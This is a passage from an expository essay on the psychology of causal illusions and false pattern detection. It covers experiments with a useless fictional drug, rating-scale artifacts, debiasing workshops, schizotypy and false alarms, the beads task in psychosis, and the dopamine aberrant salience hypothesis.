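If the treated patients who recovered have a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0.5, the original nine patients give 4/(4 + 1) − 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.80 − 0.67 = 0.13. Nine hundred patients in the same proportions would give the same answer, so on this account the illusion need not fade with training.

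However, this formula does not explain why frequent causes and outcomes strengthen the illusion. It compares two recovery rates, so changing the share of patients who take the drug has no effect on it. A rule that works with the counts does better. Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro describe one in which people compare the cases that seem to support the drug (a and d) with those that seem to count against it (b and c). In a simple form, one subtracts the weighted number of opposing cases from the weighted number of supporting cases and divides by the weighted total. With the same weights as before, the two rules give:

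| Patients who take the drug | Patients who recover | Weighted ΔP | Weighted counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Only the counting rule consistently predicts a stronger illusion as treatment and recovery become more common. But it gives 0.25 in the first row even if all four weights are equal, because it leaves out any comparison between the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients. People who used it would make the mistake even if they paid no special attention to coincidences. The weights can also vary from person to person, which makes the rule easy to fit to ratings that have already been collected and harder to refute.

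Counting coincidences may work well outside the laboratory when both events are rare. If someone eats a certain mushroom on 1% of days and falls ill on 1% of days, the two will coincide by chance on about one day in 10,000, so a single coincidence is informative. If each happened on 75% of days, they would coincide by chance on 56% of days. Someone who has learned to rely on coincidences between rare events could therefore badly misjudge a popular remedy for the common cold, because taking it and recovering are both common.

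### How much of the illusion is real?

Most of these experiments use a scale that starts at zero, so participants can only err by rating the cause too highly. Suppose half of a group would rate a drug at −20 and the other half at +20. The true average is zero, but if the first half have to choose 0 instead, the average becomes 10. People who answer at random will average 50.

Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, compared this scale with one from −100 (definitely prevents) to 100 (definitely causes). Participants watched a machine that gave electric shocks to a fictional Mr X and judged whether a light on it caused them. The researchers chose this story because people expect a medicine to help but have less reason to expect a light to cause shocks. The light had no relation to the shocks, and the average ratings were:

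| How often the light was on and how often shocks occurred | One-sided scale | Two-sided scale |
|---|---|---|
| Both 75% | 56.8 | 39.3 |
| Both 50% | 43.0 | 17.0 |

On the two-sided scale, about 70% of the illusion remained when both events were frequent and about 40% when each occurred half the time. This scale may understate the illusion somewhat, because unsure people may choose zero, its midpoint. Caution is a poor explanation for participants' answers, because overrating the light could not protect anyone from a shock.

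Ng and colleagues also asked participants how many shocks they would expect in 100 observations with the light on and in 100 with it off. When both the light and the shock were frequent, participants expected 72 with the light on and 45 with it off, although the correct answer was 75 for both. The estimate for the light being off may have been poor because they had seen only eight such observations. When the light and the shock each occurred half the time, participants expected 53 and 47, close to the correct 50, but still rated the light as a cause. They had learned the rates fairly well but apparently failed to draw the right conclusion from them.

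The psychologist Peter Lovibond and colleagues raised the further objection that equal recovery rates do not prove that a drug is useless. If doctors gave the drug to the sickest patients, and those patients recovered as often as everyone else, it probably helped. Participants in the usual task do not learn how doctors chose whom to treat, so a high rating might be a reasonable answer to an ambiguous question.

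*Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients…* (Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia, 2025) tested whether the illusion arises because people don't know how patients were chosen for treatment. Half of the 260 participants watched a coin toss decide whether each patient received the drug. They rated the drug 54.5 on average, compared with 52.5 for those who saw no coin. A second experiment added an explanation of why random assignment matters and excluded anyone who could not answer a question about it. The averages were 50.5 and 48.0 respectively, so a lack of information about how patients were chosen does not seem to cause the illusion.

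Participants did, however, explain the recoveries differently. In the first experiment, 58% said treated patients had recovered because of both the drug and whatever had cured the untreated patients, which was usually the natural course of the illness. The 24% who credited only the second cause rated the drug much lower. But participants gave their ratings before their explanations, so some may have chosen an explanation to match their rating. Barreiro and colleagues also point out that a person might think a strong immune system only boosts the drug's effect and cannot cause recovery by itself. Knowing that strong immune systems were equally common in both groups would not change that person's mind.

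### Why some people revise their ratings

*Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* (García-Arch, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia, 2024) reanalysed the ratings from the 75 students who had judged the drug after every 48 patients. It used a program to sort the students by how their ratings changed, and found that 59% had kept them high throughout. The other 41% started lower and steadily reduced their ratings, so the modest decline in the average came from a minority.

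The researchers then ran a study with 300 people representative of the UK population. After three blocks of 48 patients, the program classed 77% of participants as persistent and 23% as adjusting. Both groups expected about the same number of treated patients to recover, but the persistent group expected 19 fewer recoveries per 100 untreated patients. The persistent group also relied less on that estimate when rating the drug. In the adjusting group, people who expected 10 more recoveries per 100 untreated patients rated the drug about 7 points lower. In the persistent group, the difference was only 1.4 points.

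In a final block, participants chose whom to treat. The persistent group gave the drug to 71% of patients and the adjusting group to 40%. After watching mostly treated patients for three blocks, people could learn more by leaving patients untreated, as the adjusting group tended to do. The persistent group behaved like the paranormal believers whom Blanco, Barberia and Matute studied, who also gave a useless medicine more often. But García-Arch and colleagues had sorted participants by their earlier ratings, so the order of events is clearer in their study.

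The two groups may not be distinct types of person. The program's measure of fit cannot be calculated for a single group, so the program would have divided people into at least two even if they varied smoothly. The adjusting group was also larger in the original experiment, which had six blocks, than in the new study, which had three, so some people in the persistent group may have been learning more slowly. Both studies used the one-sided scale.

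### Teaching people to compare

Barberia, Blanco and colleagues (2013), in *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, tested an 80-minute workshop on teenagers at a summer camp for technology and robotics. The experimenters attached a bar of ordinary ferrite to each student's wrist and claimed that it improved physical and mental performance. The students solved puzzles while wearing it, but had nothing to compare their results with. They then did strength, balance and flexibility exercises, always first without the bar and then with it, so practice could explain any improvement. The experimenters next taught the students to compare what happens with and without a supposed cause while keeping everything else the same. Finally, they revealed that the bar did nothing.

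The analysis included 60 students, of whom 29 did the drug task before the workshop and 31 did it afterwards. Students who had not yet taken the workshop rated a useless drug at 61.7 on average, while those who had taken it gave the drug 30.6, a large difference of about 1.2 standard deviations. The trained students also gave the drug to fewer patients (56%, compared with 75%), which explained part of the effect. Trained and untrained students gave similar ratings to a drug that really worked (71.8 and 70.3), which suggests that having just been tricked did not make the trained students distrust every drug.

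Chow and colleagues tried a much shorter lesson. Some participants read a paragraph explaining that clinical trials compare treated patients with untreated ones. Others also judged three claims by imaginary drug companies and received feedback. In the first two experiments combined, these lessons lowered ratings of a useless drug by an average of 7.4 points on the scale from −100 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 14.2), seemingly because participants gave the drug to fewer patients.

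Converted into standard deviations, the effects when most patients recovered were:

| Training | How participants saw the patients | Reduction in the illusion |
|---|---|---|
| 80-minute workshop | One at a time, choosing whom to treat | 1.2 |
| Paragraph | One at a time, choosing whom to treat | 0.3 |
| Paragraph and three examples | One at a time, choosing whom to treat | 0.4 |
| Paragraph and three examples | One at a time, without a choice | 0.4 |
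| Paragraph and three examples | Totals on one screen | 0.5 |

Only the last of the four results for the short lessons is statistically clear. It suggests that people find the comparison easier to apply when they can see the totals. These figures also suggest that longer training works better than short reminders, whereas Chow and colleagues suggest that the two work equally well. Comparing the short and longer training is rough, since the workshop study used teenagers and a one-sided scale, while most of the other participants were adults recruited online. No lesson removed the illusion when most patients recovered.

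Both studies tested people immediately after training, using a fictitious drug they had no prior opinion about. It is therefore uncertain whether the lessons would help someone who has believed in a remedy for years, or who takes it once a day and has to remember what happened on the days without it.

Offering another explanation for the outcome can also weaken the illusion. Barreiro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people tried to stop flashes on a screen with a joystick that did nothing. Those who also saw asterisks, which they had been told would stop the flashes, rated the joystick lower. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts this, because the asterisks already predict the end of a flash and so leave less prediction error for learning about the joystick. The rule may therefore describe how learning about one cause limits learning about another, even though it is wrong about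 the effect of long training.

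## Whether people prone to psychosis see more false patterns

Of the 161 people who judged Batatrim, 149 thought the useless drug worked at least a little. Most of them will never become psychotic, so this error alone cannot distinguish patients from everyone else. False patterns could still contribute to psychosis if people prone to it see more of them or find them harder to give up.

### False alarms in healthy people

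Psychologists often look for this difference in healthy people, who take no antipsychotic drugs and can usually cope with long tests. *Apophenia as the disposition to false positives* (Scott Blain and colleagues, 2020) measured apophenia by the errors people made on computer tasks. A sample of 1,193 people had to identify digits, recognise emotions and work out what others think or intend. Another 195 people tried to detect sounds and judged associations between words. People who scored higher on psychoticism, another name for positive schizotypy, made more false alarms. So did people who scored higher on openness, a trait that covers interest in art, fantasy and sensory experience. Both links remained when the researchers controlled for intelligence, and neither trait had a detectable link with misses.

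With 1,193 people, a correlation of only 0.06 is statistically significant, although it would account for less than half of 1% of the differences between them. With 195 people, the correlation has to reach 0.14, which would account for 2%. The results are therefore good evidence that a link exists, but it could still be small.

If people high in psychoticism only required less evidence before saying yes, they would make more false alarms but fewer misses, like observer B with the hidden figures. If observer A's false alarms instead rose from 16 to 31 while misses stayed at 16, sensitivity would fall from 2.0 to 1.5 and the criterion from 0 to −0.25. Observer A would then say yes more readily, which reduces misses, but would also be worse at telling signal from noise, which increases them by the same amount. An animal that fled from more harmless rustles without escaping more predators would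 be worse off, so the smoke detector principle does not explain extra false alarms of this kind. However, misses may have fallen by too little for the tasks to detect.

In *A False-Positive Detection Bias as a Function of State and Trait Schizotypy*, Grant, Balser and colleagues (2014) looked for a similar effect with words. They showed 131 healthy people 216 strings of 15 letters, each for three quarters of a second. A third of the strings contained a real five-letter word, a third contained an invented one and the rest were random letters. Participants said whether they had seen a word and, if so, typed it. On average, they reported five or six words that were not there.

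Grant and colleagues divided the participants into three groups by positive schizotypy, and the highest group made more false alarms than the lowest. The effect was weak, accounting for about 4.5% of the variation. It was statistically significant only because they halved the p-value, from about 0.053 to 0.027, on the grounds that they were replicating an earlier finding. Halving is hard to justify when a test compares three groups at once, because such a test has no single direction. Suspicious and unusual thoughts at the time of testing predicted false alarms more clearly, but still explained only about 6% of the variation.

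The letters themselves made much more difference. People made the most false alarms when a string contained an invented word. The gap between high and low schizotypy was clearest for these strings and absent for random letters, so schizotypy seemed to matter only when something resembled a word. Hard-to-spot words led to more errors than easy ones, but this effect disappeared once Grant and colleagues took verbal intelligence into account. They chose not to analyse misses, so we cannot tell from their result whether the false alarms reflected a low criterion or low sensitivity.

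Earlier studies had conflicting results. In several of them, people listened to white noise after hearing Bing Crosby's "White Christmas", and those with more schizotypal traits more often thought they heard the song in it. Fyfe and colleagues found that such people were also more likely to see meaning in the random movement of triangles. But Simmonds-Moore found no difference in the number of false alarms, only that highly schizotypal people were more confident in theirs. Corlett and colleagues reported the same for false memories. Confidence may be more relevant to psychosis than the number of errors, since a delusion is a belief held with conviction.

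*Aberrant Salience Across Levels of Processing in Positive and Negative Schizotypy* describes a task that measured superstitious beliefs and superstitious behaviour separately. Participants had to work out what earned them a reward. People high in magical ideation, the belief in kinds of causation that most people around them consider impossible, did about as many irrelevant things as everyone else. But they tested fewer hypotheses and believed more strongly in causal links they had never tested. Foster and Kokko define superstition only by behaviour, so their definition would not capture this difference.

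### The dispute over openness

Psychologist Colin DeYoung, who supervised Blain's master's thesis, believes that openness and psychoticism belong to the same dimension of personality. On this view, psychoticism is "openness to implausible patterns". In *The neuromodulator of exploration* (2013), he argues that every symptom of positive schizotypy is a form of apophenia. People high in openness tend to notice which events go together, and he suggests that this tendency can lead them to read meaning into coincidences and noise.

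Many studies have found no link between openness and psychoticism, and Blain (2019), in *Functional Brain Networks and the Openness-Psychosis Continuum*, gives a reason. Personality questionnaires usually combine openness with intellect, which means confidence in one's own reasoning and an interest in abstract ideas. Psychoticism is positively correlated with openness but uncorrelated or negatively correlated with intellect. If its correlation is 0.3 with openness and −0.2 with intellect, and openness and intellect have a correlation of 0.4 with each other, then its correlation with their sum is only 0.06. *Conceptualizing a less paranoid schizophrenia* likewise reports that people with a strong interest in aesthetics tend to have more positive symptoms, such as unusual perceptions and beliefs, while those with a strong interest in ideas tend to have fewer.

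Blain analysed scans of 1,003 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large American brain-imaging study. People who scored higher on what openness and psychoticism have in common tended to have stronger coordination within the default network, which is active when people remember or imagine things, and weaker coordination within a network involved in controlling attention. These links remained after he controlled for intelligence, which fits DeYoung's proposal.

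However, the questionnaire measured psychoticism with only four statements. Two were about hearing or seeing things others think aren't there, and two were about doing or thinking things others would find strange. An unconventional artist could agree with the last two without having seen a false pattern, and this alone would produce some correlation with openness. Still, people who agreed with the four statements were somewhat more likely to have a family history of schizophrenia, so the answers seem to reflect more than unconventional taste.

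The opposing evidence also has weaknesses. In *A Re-Evaluation of the Utility of Symptom Checklist-90-Revised*, Gomez, Zarate and colleagues (2024) cite several studies that found no link between psychoticism and openness, and suggest that the assumption of a link may be mistaken. But their own data, from 1,594 adolescents in Athens, can't settle whether there is one. Answers to the openness questions hardly agreed with one another, with a reliability of 0.37, well below the 0.70 researchers usually want. If the true correlation between openness and psychoticism were 0.30, scales as unreliable as theirs would show only about 0.16. When Gomez and colleagues combined psychoticism and paranoid thinking into one factor, it also correlated 0.99 with a factor for anxiety, depression and similar problems. Their psychoticism scale may therefore have measured general distress more than unusual perceptions.

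Others consider the tendency to have psychotic-like experiences a basic trait in its own right, according to *The meaning of momentary psychotic-like experiences in a non-clinical sample*. Openness and psychoticism are both associated with false alarms, which supports DeYoung's view, but two separate traits could also lead to the same errors. A habit of saying yes is a less likely explanation. It would raise both questionnaire scores and false alarms, but it should also have reduced misses, and Blain and colleagues found no sign of that.

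### Causal illusions in patients

Evidence from patients is more direct, but there is less of it. Moreno-Fernández and colleagues cite two studies in which people with schizophrenia were more susceptible to causal illusions than healthy people. In one of them, Balzan and colleagues proposed that false associations between events could cause or sustain delusions. They emphasized the illusion of control, the belief that one's actions cause events they do not affect. Someone who repeatedly overestimates their influence might come to believe they have extraordinary powers, as people with grandiose delusions do.

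A stronger illusion of control can have more than one cause, though. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* reports that ordinary people often thought they had controlled events they had not influenced, but that their judgements followed chance correlations between what they did and what happened next. Such correlations are common in short sequences. If someone presses a button at random ten times and a light comes on at random half the time, the two will match at least seven times in about 17% of such sequences. Patients could have stronger illusions because they notice more of these coincidences, give them too much weight, or believe in their own control whatever they see. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare each person's ratings with the sequence that person saw.

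Samson, Livet and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, combined 128 results from 16 meta-analyses and graded the quality of each. None of the 16 gave a separate estimate for causal illusions. The evidence on false perceptions is stronger. People who have hallucinations, or are prone to them, more often attribute their own thoughts and words to an outside source. The effect is medium to large, and the evidence is of moderate to high quality. Grant and colleagues describe a study by Galdos and colleagues in which patients with schizophrenia reported meaningful speech in random noise more often than healthy people did.

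### What two beads can show

Most research on how patients reach conclusions uses the beads task. One jar contains 85 red beads and 15 blue ones, and another contains the reverse. The experimenter chooses a jar at random without revealing which, then shows participants one bead at a time, returning each to the jar, until they feel ready to name the jar. Researchers commonly classify anyone who decides after one or two beads as jumping to conclusions. Harder versions use jars with a 60:40 mixture.

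The two jars are equally likely at the start. With 85:15 jars, a red bead is 85/15, or 5.67, times as likely to come from the mostly red jar as from the other, so under Bayes' rule each red bead multiplies the odds in favor of the mostly red jar by 5.67. Two red beads bring the odds to 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. With 60:40 jars, each red bead multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so two bring them to 2.25 to 1, or 69%.

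| Beads seen | Probability of the mostly red jar, 85:15 | Probability of the mostly red jar, 60:40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 red | 85% | 60% |
| 2 red | 97% | 69% |
| 3 red | 99.5% | 77% |
| 2 red, 1 blue | 85% | 60% |
| 8 red | over 99.9% | 96% |

A blue bead cancels a red one, so only the lead of one colour over the other matters. With 85:15 jars, a person needs a lead of two beads to be 95% sure, which takes fewer than three draws on average. With 60:40 jars, they need a lead of eight, which takes about 37. Naming a jar after two red beads is therefore hardly hasty with 85:15 jars, but with 60:40 jars it will be wrong almost a third of the time.

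Whether even that is a mistake depends on how much the participant cares about being right. With 85:15 jars, waiting for a lead of two beads takes 1.7 more draws on average than deciding after the first bead, and raises the chance of a correct answer from 85% to 97%. Waiting makes sense if a correct answer is worth the trouble of drawing at least about 14 beads. With 60:40 jars, waiting for the same lead takes 2.8 more draws on average and raises accuracy only from 60% to 69%, so a correct answer has to be worth the trouble of drawing about 31 beads. Participants who get the same payment whatever they answer may have little reason to wait.

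Klevjer and Pfuhl (2023), in *The Effect of Situational Experiment Conditions on Hasty Decision Making*, tested whether being alone or in a group affects how much evidence people gather before deciding. They gave 336 students either the abstract task with jars or a version in which a fisherman catches fish of two colours from one of two ponds. Researchers invented the fish version because some participants misunderstand the jars. The average number of draws did not differ detectably between students tested alone and in groups. But in the abstract version, fewer of the students tested alone decided after one or two beads, while there was no such difference in the fish version.

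The students who did the abstract task alone may have been more careful because they were paid money, while the others got course credit. Either way, the test conditions can affect how many people appear to jump to conclusions. Klevjer and Pfuhl cite a meta-analysis of 35 studies, of which only three clearly reported these conditions and 13 reported nothing about them. If researchers tested patients individually and healthy people in groups, the healthy group might look hastier than it is, which would hide part of a real difference. The opposite arrangement would exaggerate the difference.

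### How strongly hasty decisions go with psychosis

Samson and colleagues found more evidence for jumping to conclusions than for most other reasoning biases. They call a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations a small effect, 0.55 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Comparison | Size of effect | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People with psychosis and healthy people, beads drawn | Medium | Moderate |
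| People with psychosis and healthy people, deciding after one or two beads | Large | Moderate |
| People with psychosis and people with other mental health problems, beads drawn | Medium to large | Moderate to high |
| People with schizophrenia, with and without current delusions | Small to medium | Moderate |
| Severity of delusions among patients who have them, beads drawn | None or very small | Moderate |
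| Score on a delusion questionnaire, patients and others together | Small | Moderate to high |

If the number of beads drawn were normally distributed in each group, a medium effect would mean that a randomly chosen patient draws fewer beads than a randomly chosen healthy person about 65% of the time. The groups would overlap a great deal, so many patients would be more cautious than many healthy people.

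Results within the patient group are a problem for the idea that hasty decisions produce delusions. People with psychosis tend to draw fewer beads, but among patients with delusions, those who draw fewer do not have noticeably worse delusions. Deciding after only one or two beads, however, has a medium to large association with the presence or severity of delusions. Samson and colleagues warn that such extreme answers may reflect impulsiveness, a dislike of uncertainty or a misunderstanding of the task. They suggest that the task may measure proneness to delusions rather than delusions themselves. This would explain why patients without current delusions also tend to be hasty, but it makes the theory harder to test, because people can be prone to delusions without having any.

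General cognitive ability could also produce some of the difference between patients and healthy people. The task requires participants to follow abstract instructions and keep track of evidence, and people with schizophrenia often have problems with working memory. Lopez-Morinigo, Sánchez-Escribano Martínez and colleagues (2023), in *A pilot 1-year follow-up randomised controlled trial comparing metacognitive training to psychoeducation*, recorded both IQ and performance on the task. In one arm of their trial, the 16 patients who later attended regularly had an average IQ of 110, and four had jumped to conclusions with 85:15 jars. The other 22 patients had an average IQ of 101, and 15 had jumped to conclusions. The groups were small and differed in other ways, including how well they coped with daily life. But if a study compared patients with healthy people of higher average IQ, researchers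 could easily mistake a general cognitive difficulty for a specific bias.

Poor reasoning in general does not seem to be the whole explanation, however. *Are Psychotic Experiences Related to Poorer Reflective Reasoning?* found that people with more psychotic-like experiences were more inclined to see depth in impressive-sounding but empty sentences. The correlations were modest but appeared in all three experiments. Psychotic-like experiences were unrelated to performance on tasks with a definite method of solution. The researchers concluded that such people can reason carefully but are worse at knowing when they need to. A small group of patients did no worse than healthy people on measures of deliberate reasoning, which supports the claim that they can reason carefully but not the claim that they are worse at knowing when to do so.

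### From hasty decisions to causal illusions

Moreno-Fernández and colleagues gave the beads task, with 60:40 jars, to the same people who had judged Batatrim. Those who drew fewer beads rated the useless drug higher. The correlation was −0.28 among the 100 adults and −0.33 among the 61 students, so the number of beads accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in the illusion. With samples this small, the true correlation could be as weak as −0.1 or as strong as −0.5. All the participants came from the general population, so the result connects two biases in healthy people and does not directly concern psychosis.

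The number of patients people chose to see did not explain the link between drawing fewer beads and rating the drug higher, although the researchers had expected hasty people to judge the drug before their first impressions had faded. Among the adults, each additional bead drawn went with a rating about 1.3 points lower, and the number of patients accounted for only 0.03 points of this.

Moreno-Fernández and colleagues suggest that people who jump to conclusions may instead give too much weight to evidence that fits what they already suspect. They would then pay most attention to patients who took the drug and recovered in the drug task, and feel sure sooner in the beads task. *Probing the Hypersalience Hypothesis* describes the same idea as an explanation for psychosis, in which evidence that matches a belief strongly raises a patient's confidence in it but lowers their confidence in the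 alternative less than it should.

This kind of weighting could make someone both hasty and stubborn. Suppose a person counts twice every bead that fits their first guess. After drawing one red bead in a task with 85:15 jars, they will be 97% sure that the jar is mostly red, when they should be 85% sure. If they draw five red and five blue beads in a task with 60:40 jars, they should favour neither jar, but they will be 88% sure of their first guess. More evidence does not correct the error, because each new bead that fits their guess outweighs one that doesn't.

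Poor motivation could also explain the correlation, because the participants' pay or course credit did not depend on their accuracy. Someone who wanted to finish quickly might draw one or two beads and then leave the rating near the middle of the scale, which counts as an illusion when the drug is useless. Poor motivation may have weakened the link, as the researchers think, but it could equally have created some of it. Rewarding correct answers in both tasks would help to show which happened.

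### Forming a false belief and failing to give it up

The beads task ends when the participant chooses a jar, so it doesn't measure how they would respond if later beads contradicted them. If the jars hold two colours in opposite 60:40 mixes, and two misleading beads lead someone to choose the wrong jar, the next 30 beads will on average include six more of the colour that counts against their choice. Someone who kept watching and updated correctly should then be about 16% sure of their first answer. A hasty person who keeps learning will therefore hold many false beliefs, but only briefly. Delusions last, so they require either continuing evidence that seems to support them or a failure to revise them.

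Belief inflexibility is difficulty in re-evaluating an established belief. Samson and colleagues found moderate- to high-quality evidence that it has a medium association with the overall severity of delusions and a medium to large one with how firmly patients believe them. It has small associations with how much patients think about their delusions and how distressing they find them.

The larger effects are partly due to how researchers measure inflexibility. Many use an interview that includes asking patients whether they could be mistaken about their delusion and how they would react to evidence against it. Patients who are completely certain of a delusion will almost inevitably seem inflexible on such questions, so the interview itself partly creates the strong correlation between inflexibility and conviction. Other studies use a task unrelated to the patient's own beliefs, in which participants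 interpret an event and then receive evidence for a different interpretation. In these studies the association with conviction is only small to medium, and the evidence is too poor to rely on. It is therefore uncertain whether people with delusions resist correction in general or only when it concerns their delusions.

Samson and colleagues also describe a model by Broyd and colleagues in which jumping to conclusions helps a delusion to form, along with readily accepting absurd explanations and finding neutral events important. Ignoring contrary evidence, favouring supporting evidence and misjudging one's own memory then keep the delusion going. This would explain why the severity of existing delusions is so weakly related to the number of beads people draw before deciding.

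But the model also requires these biases to come before the delusion, and Samson and colleagues found no meta-analysis of studies that followed people over time. When someone who already has delusions is both hasty and inflexible, the biases or the delusion could have come first, and the delusion might even have produced the biases. Someone who believes that a hidden enemy is arranging events has a reason to distrust the experimenter's evidence and may see little point in asking for more.

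### What happens when therapists target the biases

If these biases help cause delusions, reducing them should weaken the delusions. Steffen Moritz and Todd Woodward developed metacognitive training for this purpose in 2007. Therapists use slides and exercises to teach patients about errors such as jumping to conclusions, without directly discussing the patients' own delusions. The training aims to make patients less certain of their first interpretation.

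The training has changed the biases very little. In a meta-analysis of 19 studies with 931 participants, which Samson and colleagues include in their review, the average improvement was 0.16 standard deviations. The effect was not statistically significant in the 14 randomised trials alone. An earlier meta-analysis of several kinds of psychological treatment, mostly versions of metacognitive training, found a small effect overall, with a small to medium effect in studies with a high risk of bias but little or none in those with a low risk.

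Lopez-Morinigo and colleagues reported a more encouraging result for the beads task. They assigned 77 outpatients to metacognitive training or to education about their illness, but analysed only the 34 who attended at least four sessions. In the training group, the number who jumped to conclusions with 60:40 jars fell from nine of 18 to two, while in the education group it stayed at five of 16. The fall in the training group was statistically significant, but the difference between the groups after treatment would arise by chance about one time in five. More of the training group had also jumped to conclusions at the start, so that group had more room to improve. Insight into the illness, the trial's main outcome, did not differ detectably between the groups.

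Other meta-analyses have found that metacognitive training has a small to medium effect in reducing psychotic symptoms, which is larger than its effect on the biases through which it is meant to work. Samson and colleagues suggest that the tests may be too crude to detect changes in bias, or that the training helps in some other way. It might, for example, lift patients' mood or give them regular contact with people who take their experiences seriously. A treatment that hardly changes the biases provides little evidence about whether they cause delusions, even if patients get better. A fairer test would need training that has a large and lasting effect on how patients gather evidence and revise their beliefs, and would need to measure whether this change came before any improvement in their delusions.

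## Dopamine and the feeling that neutral events matter

Antipsychotic drugs are the main treatment for psychosis, and nearly all of them block receptors for dopamine, a substance that some neurons release to influence others. In *Psychosis as a State of Aberrant Salience*, Shitij Kapur (2003) complained that doctors had no simple answer for patients who asked how a chemical imbalance could lead to delusions. He proposed the aberrant salience hypothesis to give them one.

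Dopamine normally helps events connected with reward or punishment attract attention. *Aberrant Salience Across Levels of Processing in Positive and Negative Schizotypy* gives the example of a newspaper left open at a story about email hacking. If neurons release dopamine at the wrong moment, just as a person glances at the newspaper, the story will feel important. After weeks or years of such moments, the person looks for an explanation and concludes that someone is monitoring their email. They then take strangers' glances and newspaper headlines as confirmation.

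One patient whom Kapur quotes "became fascinated by the little insignificant things around me". Healthy people also have moments like this, but theirs pass. Kapur thought the delusion brings relief, much as Conrad's apophany could, and that its content comes from the person's culture. For example, someone in an African village might blame a shaman, and someone in Toronto the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

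### What dopamine normally does

Animals release dopamine before they get a reward, and unpleasant events also involve it. Drugs that block it make animals less eager for food without obviously making them enjoy the food less. These findings count against researchers' earlier view that dopamine produces pleasure.

In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague proposed that dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error, which is the prediction error of the Rescorla–Wagner rule applied to rewards. In 2003 Kapur preferred a different theory, in which dopamine turns a neutral piece of information into something that attracts or repels. He combined the two in *How antipsychotics become anti-‘psychotic’* (2004), according to which dopamine neurons signal errors in less than a second, while the dopamine they release keeps an event important for longer. *The neuromodulator of exploration* instead proposes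 that some dopamine neurons signal value and others signal salience. If that is right, a fault in one group might not appear in a test of the other.

Under the learning rule, badly timed dopamine could do lasting damage. Suppose a man changes his expectations by 40% of each error, and the dopamine adds 0.5 to the error whenever he sees a certain neighbour, whose appearance predicts nothing. The neighbour's value to him rises from 0 to 0.2 after one meeting and 0.32 after two, and eventually settles at 0.5, where the negative error when nothing happens cancels the extra dopamine. The neighbour will keep seeming significant as long as the faulty release continues, however many uneventful meetings they have. Fletcher and Frith made a related argument, summarised by García-León and colleagues, that a person who keeps getting false errors will keep changing their view of the world to account for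 them, but no change can remove the errors because the world did not cause them.

Each link in Kapur's chain makes a prediction:

| Link | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Neurons release dopamine at the wrong times | The dopamine system is overactive in psychosis, and drugs that release dopamine can bring psychosis on |
| The dopamine marks neutral events | Patients respond to irrelevant events as if they mattered |
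| The person feels that these events mean something | The feeling comes before any delusion |
| A delusion explains the feeling | Reducing the feeling weakens the delusion's hold, though the belief may outlast it |

### How antipsychotic drugs fit

In 1956 Courvoisier trained rats to avoid a bell that signalled an electric shock. After being given an antipsychotic drug, the rats stopped avoiding the bell, although they could still move and still reacted to the shock. Kapur argues that the drugs likewise make a patient's ideas and voices feel less important without erasing them. Patients often say first that a symptom "doesn't bother me as much", and many still believe that the voice was real.

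If a drug cancelled the extra 0.5 in the example, each uneventful meeting would reduce the neighbour's value by 40%, from 0.5 to 0.3, then 0.18 and 0.11. The false importance would fade gradually with experience, and would return if the man stopped taking the drug. Kapur describes a patient whose delusions concerned police "from the 52nd division" and who would probably fear the same division in a relapse. The hypothesis also explains why patients dislike the drugs, which reduce the importance of things they love as well as things they fear.

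The speed of recovery alone gives the hypothesis little support, because the hypothesis fits either a fast or a slow response. In 2003 Kapur used gradual unlearning to explain why patients took weeks to improve. A year later he reported that improvement began sooner. In a meta-analysis of 42 studies with 7,450 patients, psychosis improved within the first week, and a trial with 311 patients found an effect within 24 hours. He then took the fast response as evidence of a close link between dopamine and psychosis. Both observations can be true, since a voice could become less troubling in a day and less believable over months. The hypothesis would get more support if patients consistently stopped being troubled by a delusion before they began to doubt it.

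Kapur acknowledged that a drug can relieve psychosis by blocking dopamine even if dopamine did not cause the psychosis. *On Biology, Phenomenology, and Pharmacology in Schizophrenia*, a letter responding to his 2003 paper, added that strong dopamine blockade does little for up to 30% of patients with schizophrenia, and that clozapine, the most effective antipsychotic, blocks dopamine's D2 receptors only modestly. The following year Kapur agreed that D2 receptors could not fully explain psychosis.

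### Do patients make too much dopamine?

The claim that the dopamine system is overactive has the best support of any link in the chain. To test it, researchers inject a radioactive form of L-DOPA, the substance from which neurons make dopamine, and use positron emission tomography (PET) to measure how fast the brain takes it up. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving the heterogeneity of dopamine subsystems dysfunction in schizophrenia*, combined PET studies that compared patients with healthy people. In the striatum, a structure deep in the brain with a rich supply of dopamine, they found the following differences:

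| Patients | Number | Extra dopamine synthesis, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Never treated with antipsychotics | 45 | 0.74 |
| Not taking antipsychotics, including those never treated | 93 | 0.38 |
| Taking antipsychotics | 121 | 0.06 (not statistically clear) |
| All patients | 214 | 0.21 (not statistically clear) |

A difference of 0.38 means that a randomly chosen unmedicated patient makes more dopamine than a randomly chosen healthy person about 61% of the time. The figure is 70% for patients who have never taken the drugs. Many patients therefore make ordinary amounts of dopamine.

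*The relationship between striatal dopamine and anterior cingulate glutamate* reports no detectable change in dopamine synthesis in 18 people with a first episode of psychosis after at least five weeks of treatment, so the low figure for medicated patients may not mean that the drugs reduce synthesis. This fits Kapur's view that the drugs block dopamine's effects without changing its source. The figure may instead be low because the medicated groups included more people whom the drugs do not help. *Dopamine Dynamics and Neurobiology of Non-Response to Antipsychotics* describes a study in which such patients made less dopamine than those who responded. Some people may have a form of psychosis to which Kapur's hypothesis does not apply.

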